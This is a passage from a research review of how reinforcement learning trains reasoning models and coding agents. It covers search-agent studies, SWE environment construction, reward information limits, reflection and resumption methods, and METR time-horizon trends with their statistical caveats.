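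One of their examples asks for the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to search for the film to learn the director's name before it can search for the director. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can't base a second search on the first result, however many attempts it makes. Similarly, a coding agent can't tell from the shop owner's complaint about missing orders that the server uses Berlin time. It has to look that up before it can reproduce the bug on purpose.

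Zhai and colleagues therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can interact with the environment up to T times. With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k. Increasing k shows how much it helps to try again, and increasing T shows how much it helps to have information that the agent can get only by acting.

They tested three types of task, with 100 problems each:

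- mathematics problems from MATH-500, without any tools
- comparison questions, which need two facts that the agent can search for separately
- bridge questions, such as the one about the director, in which the second search depends on the result of the first

Each question in the two types with search came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 comparison and bridge questions, and fine-tuned another on expert search records for the same questions. Each model then attempted every test problem 64 times at each of several values of T. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once, with up to five interactions for the search questions.

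| Task | Starting model | Expert imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost through reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On bridge questions, the pattern was the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. With one attempt, the starting model was slightly better, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The model trained with reinforcement learning was ahead from about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had expanded what the agent could do but made it slightly less reliable.

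The numbers are too small to support that conclusion on their own. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The two kinds of search question together have ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that a model can never solve a problem, because a problem it solves 1% of the time would go unsolved in 53% of such tests.

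The comparison with imitation is clearer. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the model trained on expert records did not, and missed only one that the latter solved. The imitation model's searches had become much less varied, with an average of 14.7 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a bridge question, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 45.5 after reinforcement learning. Variety helps when an agent may try many times, so it might also explain part of reinforcement learning's lead over the starting model.

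Neither the trained agent nor the starting model benefited from searching beyond about two interactions, which is all that most bridge questions need. In the agent's successful attempts, the search queries had a perplexity of 2.07 under the starting model, and the reasoning about the results had a higher perplexity of 3.08. This suggests that training mainly changed how the agent used what it found. The researchers also let one model answer from the other's search results, but the differences in accuracy could have been due to chance.

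Zhai and colleagues describe the cause as reweighting, meaning that training makes the model's more successful existing strategies more likely. Yue and colleagues say something similar about mathematics. In a task with several dependent steps, however, small improvements at each step multiply, so reweighting may be enough to let the model solve new problems. The study by Zhai and colleagues covers only one seven-billion-parameter model, one search tool and ten paragraphs per question. It gives a good reason to test agents separately but does not settle how much reinforcement learning adds to long programming tasks.

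### When each view holds

The disagreement depends largely on how well pretraining covers the task. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied this coverage by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applying GRPO to problems of different lengths. An answer counted only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

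On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved single-try accuracy but never pass@128. It only made existing solutions more likely, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could still occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

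Reinforcement learning therefore mostly makes existing methods more reliable when the base model's training already covered that kind of problem well, as with school mathematics. It can build new methods when the model can carry out the parts but seldom combines them, and some practice problems require the combination but are easy enough to solve occasionally. The invented grammar met these conditions. If the parts are missing, the model first needs other training text or a teacher.

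Zhang and colleagues also measured how much pretraining text about a new setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can carry a skill over to it. They put the same kinds of arithmetic into a second story setting, as if problems about animals in a zoo became problems about teachers in a school. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining text, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over. When it made up 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, reinforcement learning succeeded on problems with up to 20 operations. If larger models behave similarly, the scattered records of trial and error on the web may be more useful than we would expect from their number, because reinforcement learning can extend a skill that the model has seen only in simple form.

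## How do coding agents learn from their own attempts?

When a coding agent changes "less than" to "less than or equal to" and a test then fails, the trace records both the failure and the agent's response. Coding environments can therefore produce the kind of process data that is hardest to find on the web. But they are expensive to build and run, and even an attempt that takes hours usually ends in a single pass-or-fail result.

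### From pull request to environment

Many environments start as pull requests on GitHub. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team converts them automatically. A language model first separates each pull request's changes to the program from its changes to the tests. The team restores the repository to its state before the fix, and a building agent installs the necessary software and writes a script that runs the tests. The script has to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code; otherwise, the agent revises it. A language model also rejects any script that only searches the source code for certain words, because finding them wouldn't show that the program works.

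The linked issue becomes the task description. *One to More, More to One* (2026) formally defines the usual set-up, in which the coding agent can explore and run the code but sees neither the human fix nor the results of the hidden tests. Some of these tests fail before the fix and should pass after it. Others already pass and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

The Qwen team built 807,693 environments from a pool of 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. SWE-Gym, one of the first open collections for training coding agents, had 2,438 tasks, according to *SWE-TRACE* (2026). Other developers have built fewer but larger tasks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes 10,159 environments in which the agent has to rebuild a whole repository and the repository's own tests check the result.

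Chen and colleagues found that automatic conversion leaves some tasks with ambiguous descriptions and tests that don't match the descriptions, so a correct fix can fail. *GLM-5* (2026) adds the necessary requirements to the task description to reduce such mismatches.

The selection also favours certain kinds of work, because the Qwen team discarded very large changes and any pull request without tests. It would have discarded the clock-change fix, which touched only one file and so included no test. To turn that fix into an environment, the developer would have to add a test, such as one that builds the report for the October Sunday and counts the orders.

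### One attempt at the clock-change bug

Suppose she did. An agent's attempt might then go like this:

| What the agent does | What happens | In the public commit? |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the report for the October Sunday | The report is complete, because the environment's clock is set to Greenwich time | No |
| Sets the time zone to Berlin and tries again | The late-evening orders are missing | No |
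| Changes "less than" to "less than or equal to" | The orders are still missing, and the test for an order at midnight fails | No |
| Reverts the change and prints the start and end of the day | The day ends at 11 p.m. | No |
| Adds 25 hours instead of 24 on the last Sunday in October, then tries the Sunday in March when the clocks go forward | October is right, but the March report includes orders from early Monday | No |
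| Looks up the next local midnight instead | Both reports are right and all visible tests pass | Yes |

The hidden tests then pass and the attempt earns a reward of 1.

An agent that stopped after the fifth step would have earned the same reward, because the hidden test covers only October. Training can reinforce the March check only if some test depends on it or it happens to accompany success.

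### Rewarding similarity to the human fix

In early 2025, before such large collections were available, researchers at Meta tried to do without environments. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct an issue together with the full text of the files that needed changing and some that didn't. The model reasoned about the problem and wrote a fix without running anything. A fix in the wrong format scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the similarity between the model's patch and the one that humans had merged, which a standard Python function calculates as

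similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both patches.

This reward takes little compute and gives partial credit. When the researchers instead rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because programmers can write the same fix in many ways. But similarity is a poor measure of whether code works. If two 100-character patches differ in one character, the score is 2 × 99/200 = 0.99, even if that character turns "less than" into "greater than". A correct fix that finds the next midnight in a different way could score much lower. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage such alternatives.

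Reinforcement learning improved the model, but by less than the headline figures suggest. When the model had the right files and one try, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 5.4% to 34.8%. Some of that gain may have come from better formatting, because the original Llama put only 12.2% of its answers in the required format. A version trained to imitate synthetic worked examples reached 29.6%, about five points below the version trained with reinforcement learning. The published result of 41.0% came from writing 500 candidate fixes per issue and using generated tests to choose among them. With 20 candidates, the score was 33.6%.

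Wei and colleagues also report "aha moments" in which the model questions its first explanation of a bug. The model never saw a failed test, so it could reconsider only what it had read or written. This kind of training can therefore teach an agent to reason about a fix, but not to respond to results. The researchers list the lack of feedback from the environment as a limitation.

### Rewarding fixes that pass the tests

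Researchers first used environments with working tests mainly to train models by imitation. Wei and colleagues note that the models trained with SWE-Gym learned from the outputs of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later in 2025, researchers trained an agent called DeepSWE in such environments, and *SWE-TRACE* cites it as evidence that this training can substantially improve performance on long software tasks.

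In 2026 the Qwen team used its environments for both methods. For reinforcement learning, it first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the starting model. Each attempt could last up to 200 turns and 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a collection of issues in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. The score fluctuated, so the lasting gain may be slightly smaller.

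To produce examples for imitation, the team had a larger Qwen model attempt the tasks and kept 500,000 successful attempts, averaging 60,000 tokens each. The total of 30 billion tokens is about twice the size of OpenWebMath. Mid-training on these traces raised another Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 31% to over 46%. The two gains are not directly comparable because the models differ, but the second shows that recorded attempts can be useful as ordinary training text.

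The Qwen team trained this model to predict command output as well as the agent's own words. A model trained this way on the clock-change trace would learn to predict that the midnight test fails after the wrong edit. Reinforcement learning usually uses command output only as context and doesn't train the model to predict it.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that "agentless" reinforcement learning, in which the model does not use tools to explore the repository, also improved its results when it worked as an agent with tools. NVIDIA then trained the model in full environments, with 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks per training step. Each attempt could use up to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens. If every attempt reached the token limit, one step would use 262 million tokens.

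### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time, because failure is then almost certain in advance.

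The rewards in a training run can carry very little information. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a run consists of 80 steps, each with eight attempts at 16 tasks, and each attempt can include up to 80 tool calls. That makes 10,240 attempts. Their rewards carry at most one bit each, for a total of 1,280 bytes, about the size of 200 words of plain text.

Larger groups only partly solve GRPO's problem with groups that contain no success. If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. With NVIDIA's groups of 64, the probability is 47%, but each group requires four times as many attempts.

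Each of these failures wastes more time and computation when attempts are long. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single attempt can take hours, and that Qwen3.8-27B averaged 148 steps and 17 million tokens per attempt on 113 long programming tasks. (The tasks come from a benchmark called DeepSWE, which is unrelated to the 2025 agent of the same name.) One wrong edit near the end can reduce the reward to zero even if everything before it was right.

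In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares how much information per token reinforcement learning and pretraining provide. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, so each token provides at most about 16 bits. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits late in pretraining, when the model can already predict most tokens well. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, an attempt of 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that the switch to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

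Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Learning whether a fix works, for example, is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A model also needs little information to choose among methods it already has. If it knows eight ways to start on a bug, three bits are enough to identify the best one. The argument is therefore less of a problem for training that makes existing methods more reliable than for training that has to build new knowledge from nothing.

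He suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits how broadly models improve, so they get much better at the kinds of task they practise but improve less on others. A result in *SPROUT* fits this: ordinary GRPO on GitHub issues raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on similar but harder issues from 62.7% to 74.5%, while its score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 49.4% to 39.3%. One model is not enough to establish the pattern, and unstable training could also have caused the drop.

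### How gains grow with computing power

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models to estimate how much computing power further gains require. For o1, using 100 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME problems from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much for inference, so that the model could think for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. On a logarithmic scale, accuracy rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with inference, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 100² = 10,000 times as much computing power.

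Early gains nevertheless required little extra computing power because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from the company xAI suggested that the two were equal for its model Grok 4 in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected that developers could afford to increase reinforcement learning by another 10 or 100 times, but not much further.

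His estimate relies mostly on one company's charts and on mathematics problems. The low number of bits per token doesn't fully explain why the line is flatter. If each unit of computing power taught the model a fixed fraction of what it does in pretraining, the line would shift to the right on a logarithmic scale without becoming flatter. It would become flatter if each attempt used more computing power as training went on, which happened with R1-Zero. The forecast also assumes that developers won't find ways for models to learn more from each attempt.

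Other researchers have fitted curves to training runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve for the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1, it reaches 40% at C_mid, 50% at three times C_mid and 56% at nine times C_mid.

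*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most training runs end long before any ceiling on performance becomes visible, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the results about as well as an S-shaped curve. In mathematics, both gave reliable forecasts up to about twice the computing power used to fit them, but forecasts for coding were less accurate because training was noisier. Developers therefore can't use either curve to predict the effect of a 10,000-fold increase in computing power.

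### Easier tasks, partial credit and shorter steps

Developers can get more successes by starting the agent on easier tasks. *Marathoner* (2026) draws on 100,000 pull requests for major software releases and sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, so the agent can progress from short tasks to very long ones. Developers can also give credit for progress within an attempt, as *SWE-MILE* (2026) does with milestones. In the clock-change example, reproducing the missing orders could count as a milestone even if the fix later failed.

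Researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University combined partial credit with shorter subtasks in *Frontis-MA1* (2026). Their agent does machine learning engineering, writing programs that train a model on given data, for instance to identify a plant from its leaves. They built 5,758 environments, mostly from competitions and data sets on the website Kaggle. Each environment runs the agent's programs and scores their predictions against hidden answers.

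The researchers trained the agent on individual steps rather than whole attempts, which may involve hundreds of programs. The steps were of four kinds: writing a first draft, improving a working program, repairing a broken one and combining two programs. Stronger models supplied 26,259 examples for the agent to imitate, including 9,014 revision steps. When a program worked only after several repairs, the final program alone would not show which repairs had led to it, so the researchers went back to the step before the first repair and had a language model pick out the useful steps from there.

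Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards that depended on how well each program scored. Because the search keeps only the best program it finds, the training formula strongly favours the top result in a group:

Aᵢ ≈ exp(βrᵢ) / (average of exp(βrⱼ) over the other attempts) − 1

If four programs earn rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and β is 4, the best gets an advantage of +3.98 and the second best only +0.17. GRPO would give them +1.13 and +0.60. The researchers also preferred to start from programs whose earlier revisions had produced varied results, since the model can't learn from a group of equal results.

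In one test, the trained agent built a leaf classifier over 12 hours of computing. It first corrected how the program encoded the plant species and removed random colour changes that were irrelevant to the task. It then combined an image model with measurements of the leaves, and later replaced the image model with a better one. The error measure fell from 0.446 after the first successful repair to 0.030.

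Across 22 Kaggle tasks with three runs each, the agent won medals in 40 of 66 runs (60.61%), compared with 26 (39.39%) for its starting model using the same search program. A second, slightly smaller model improved from 34.85% to 53.03%, so the gain is probably not a fluke. But these comparisons measure the combined effect of imitation and reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement surely came from the stronger models' examples, and the figures don't show how much the revision steps added to the finished drafts.

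### Writing a reflection between attempts

A failed attempt often produces much more information than a score. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model use this information before trying again. After its first attempt, the model receives feedback, writes a reflection on what to change, and makes a second attempt with the reflection in view. The reflection earns the same reward as the second attempt, so training favours reflections that work. Finally, the model learns to imitate its successful second attempts from the original task alone, so it doesn't need a reflection in later use.

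The experiments used two small models on two grid games and a question-answering task with a search tool. In FrozenLake, the player crosses ice without falling into holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models were not given the rules of the games and had to work them out by playing. To keep the amount of computation similar, ordinary reinforcement learning used ten attempts per task, while the new method used five first attempts and five second attempts. The table shows the average final reward, where 1 is the maximum. The last column shows the results when the model saw its whole first attempt and a general instruction to do better, but wrote no reflection.

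| Task and model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With reflection | Second attempt without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Sokoban, Olmo-3-7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Questions, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Questions, Olmo-3-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Reflection helped in every row. The most striking gain was for Qwen playing Sokoban, but about two thirds of it remained without reflection, so much of the benefit came from having a second try after seeing the first. The set-up also favours reflection because a model that doesn't know the rules can discover one in its first attempt and write it down. A coding agent usually knows the programming language but not the cause of the bug, and Shi and colleagues did not test the method on code.

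Reflections may be useful even if the second attempt fails. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own reviews of past attempts without requiring a successful retry.

### Resuming a failed attempt

If a coding agent starts from scratch after a failed attempt, it loses the work it did correctly. *SPROUT* avoids this by saving the environment's files and the agent's context after every turn. When an attempt fails, the same model reads the trace and the hidden test results, chooses a point to return to, and writes a new first action from there. The agent then continues without seeing the test results. If it succeeds, training reinforces the continuation and usually the earlier steps it built on.

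Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with this method and with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks.

| Training | Hard GitHub issues | Long programming tasks | Command-line tasks | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | n/a |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 hours |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 hours |

SPROUT solved only four more of the 113 long programming tasks than the untrained model, so that gain could be due to chance. The other two gains are larger.

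Most of the benefit seems to come from the test results and the new first action. Liu and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.6 Luna, without training it. With the full method, the model solved 85.8% of the long tasks. When it was told only that an attempt had failed, and not which tests had failed, it solved 53.1%. When it returned to the chosen point without a new first action, it solved 49.6%, not far above the 42.5% it solved in a single attempt.

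Learning from each failure before trying again worked better than planning many tries at once. With up to eight new tries per task, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 76.1% of the tasks when it planned all eight together and 91.2% when it reviewed each failure before planning the next. The second approach also used 29% fewer tokens, but its tries can't run at the same time. The results support the idea behind Zhai and colleagues' PASS@(k,T), that more attempts can't always replace information gained by acting.

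Resuming from an earlier point changes what the agent learns. If it returns to the moment before it changed "less than" and prints the start and end of the day instead, the new trace contains neither the wrong edit nor the revert. The last stage of Shi and colleagues' method has a similar effect, because it trains the model on the second attempt without showing it the first. Both methods teach an agent more about avoiding mistakes than recovering from them. The repair steps in *Frontis-MA1* teach recovery instead, since each begins with a broken program and its error message. An agent working alone for hours will still make mistakes, so developers have a reason to keep some traces that contain them.

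## Did this training lengthen the tasks that AI can finish?

The length of the software tasks that AI can finish has grown faster since 2024, when developers began training reasoning models and coding agents on the models' own attempts. It used to double about every seven months and now doubles in less than four. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this speedup, mainly because it taught models to use long traces well. But developers changed several other things at about the same time, and the available comparisons don't cleanly separate the causes.

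### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. To calculate it, METR needs to know how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's task suite had 228 tasks in early 2026. For 29% of them, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

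An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The formula in METR (2026) is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's results.

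The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If an agent fixed the clock-change bug in ten minutes, the bug would still count as an afternoon's work. It might count as more, because the people METR times are new to the code, unlike the shop's own developer.

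On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

METR gives debugging a complex system as a typical task of several hours, because each repair can expose further problems, and a person needs to remember the earlier attempts to understand these problems. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. The failed attempts in work like debugging rarely reach the web, so the time horizon is a relevant test of whether a model's own attempts can make up for what web text lacks.

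### How fast the horizon has grown

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR had added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimate again with longer tasks.

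| Estimate | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Update with longer tasks | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of the faster trend comes from the choice of tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. But the old tasks also show an acceleration, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

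In the January estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour, GPT-5 three and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.5 a little over five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was corrected in March to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks of that length.

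Forecasters who expected reinforcement learning to lengthen horizons were first too optimistic and then too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce eight-hour horizons by about mid-2025. In August 2025, he found that progress had been somewhat faster than the old trend, but without a very large jump. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR then used. Six months later, METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was well over eight hours.

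Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she considered this much too low. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. It solved four of those reliably and the rest at least once.

Greenblatt's forecast was therefore off by roughly half a year. The result fits a gradual effect of reinforcement learning better than a sudden one, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

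### How much to trust the numbers

The doubling time is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

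Errors that affect all tasks equally matter little for the trend, because they multiply every horizon by the same factor. Errors that grow with task length are more serious. METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR (2026) warns that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the acceleration measured in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it had, the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

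Small changes in method also affect horizon estimates more as models approach the suite's longest tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend, because a 20% loss is about a third of a doubling, and the horizon had doubled six or seven times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

Five of METR's tasks are research problems published online, and Opus 4.6 did very well on them. Without these and the other public tasks, its time horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR suspects that the estimate dropped simply because a few tasks can change it a lot.

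The shape of the logistic curve can also cause better results to produce a shorter horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can only allow for this by becoming shallower everywhere. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different objection, about what a given increase means. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using results from 26 AI models, they replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI, so progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks took much less improvement than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

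Models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which is also when reasoning models appeared. But the acceleration doesn't seem to come from an easy stretch of the scale, because ability on these tasks accelerated too. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it to human time. After a linear rescaling, this matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and a linear rescaling can't create or remove a bend in a trend.

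Growth also stayed fast above 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to 12 in just under a year, doubling about every three months. Across the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time ranges from about two months to about five, which is still shorter than seven months. Two models are a small basis for a trend, but they show that the flat stretch can't explain all of the acceleration.

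These horizons may not carry over to other work. In a separate study, METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, though horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. METR also notes that developers can turn any task with an automatic score into a training environment. METR's suite consists of such tasks, so reinforcement learning may improve results on the suite more than results at work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's tasks suggest.

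### Did the trend change when reasoning models appeared?

If reinforcement learning lengthened horizons, progress should have sped up when developers began to use much more of it, and on other tests as well as METR's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
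- an index that the researchers built from several mathematics tests
- an index from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. These included a single straight line, several curves that bend upwards, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The group fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted later results, mainly over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is stricter than checking which curve best fits all the data, because a very flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

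Across the first three measures, the pair of lines fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Since METR's horizon is on a logarithmic scale, doubling the slope halves the doubling time.

The timing fits reinforcement learning, but also other explanations. Epoch AI warns that heavier use of reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. A trend line for "reasoning models" therefore reflects the combined effect of all three. For any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well. These curves imply steady acceleration without a break, so the data don't show conclusively that the trend changed when reasoning models appeared. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches a similar conclusion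 about METR's data alone.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The test allows only five submissions of code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

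Either reinforcement learning or extra inference compute could explain this difference. Progress sped up where developers could reward it, which fits reinforcement learning as the cause. But a model that can't run its code or keep trying also has less opportunity to benefit from extra inference compute, so WeirdML would lag under that explanation too. A change in slope is also hard to detect on WeirdML, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

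### Models that share a base

A better test compares two models that started from the same base model, only one of which received reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly meet these conditions. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and METR has measured the length of tasks each can finish.

DeepSeek reported that V3 solved 39.2% of the 2024 AIME problems in a single try and R1 solved 79.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 scored 49.2%. The training had doubled accuracy in competition mathematics but added only about seven points in software. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain to having used little reinforcement learning on software tasks, because their tests take a long time to run.

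Comparing R1 with V3 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1 also learned from thousands of written examples of reasoning, so some of its lead may come from imitation. V3 learned from the traces of an R1-series model in its later training, which would make the difference look smaller. R1's training also focused mainly on reasoning before answering, not on working with tools for many turns, so its result is weak evidence about the coding agents that developers trained later.

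The previous studies of coding agents offer further comparisons. They report success rates instead of time horizons, but METR's formula gives a rough conversion. Rearranged, it becomes

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. If training multiplies the odds on the same tasks by r, the horizon h grows by a factor of r^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, β was about 0.6, because its 50% horizon was 12 hours but its 80% horizon was only a little over one hour. The table uses values of β from 0.6 to 1.

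| Starting model and training | Tasks | Before | After | Implied change in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compared with R1 | GitHub issues | 42.0% | 49.2% | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewards for passing tests | GitHub issues in several languages | About 32% | 42.0% | 1.5 to 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.8-27B, GRPO | Hard GitHub issues | 62.7% | 74.5% | 1.7 to 2.5 times |
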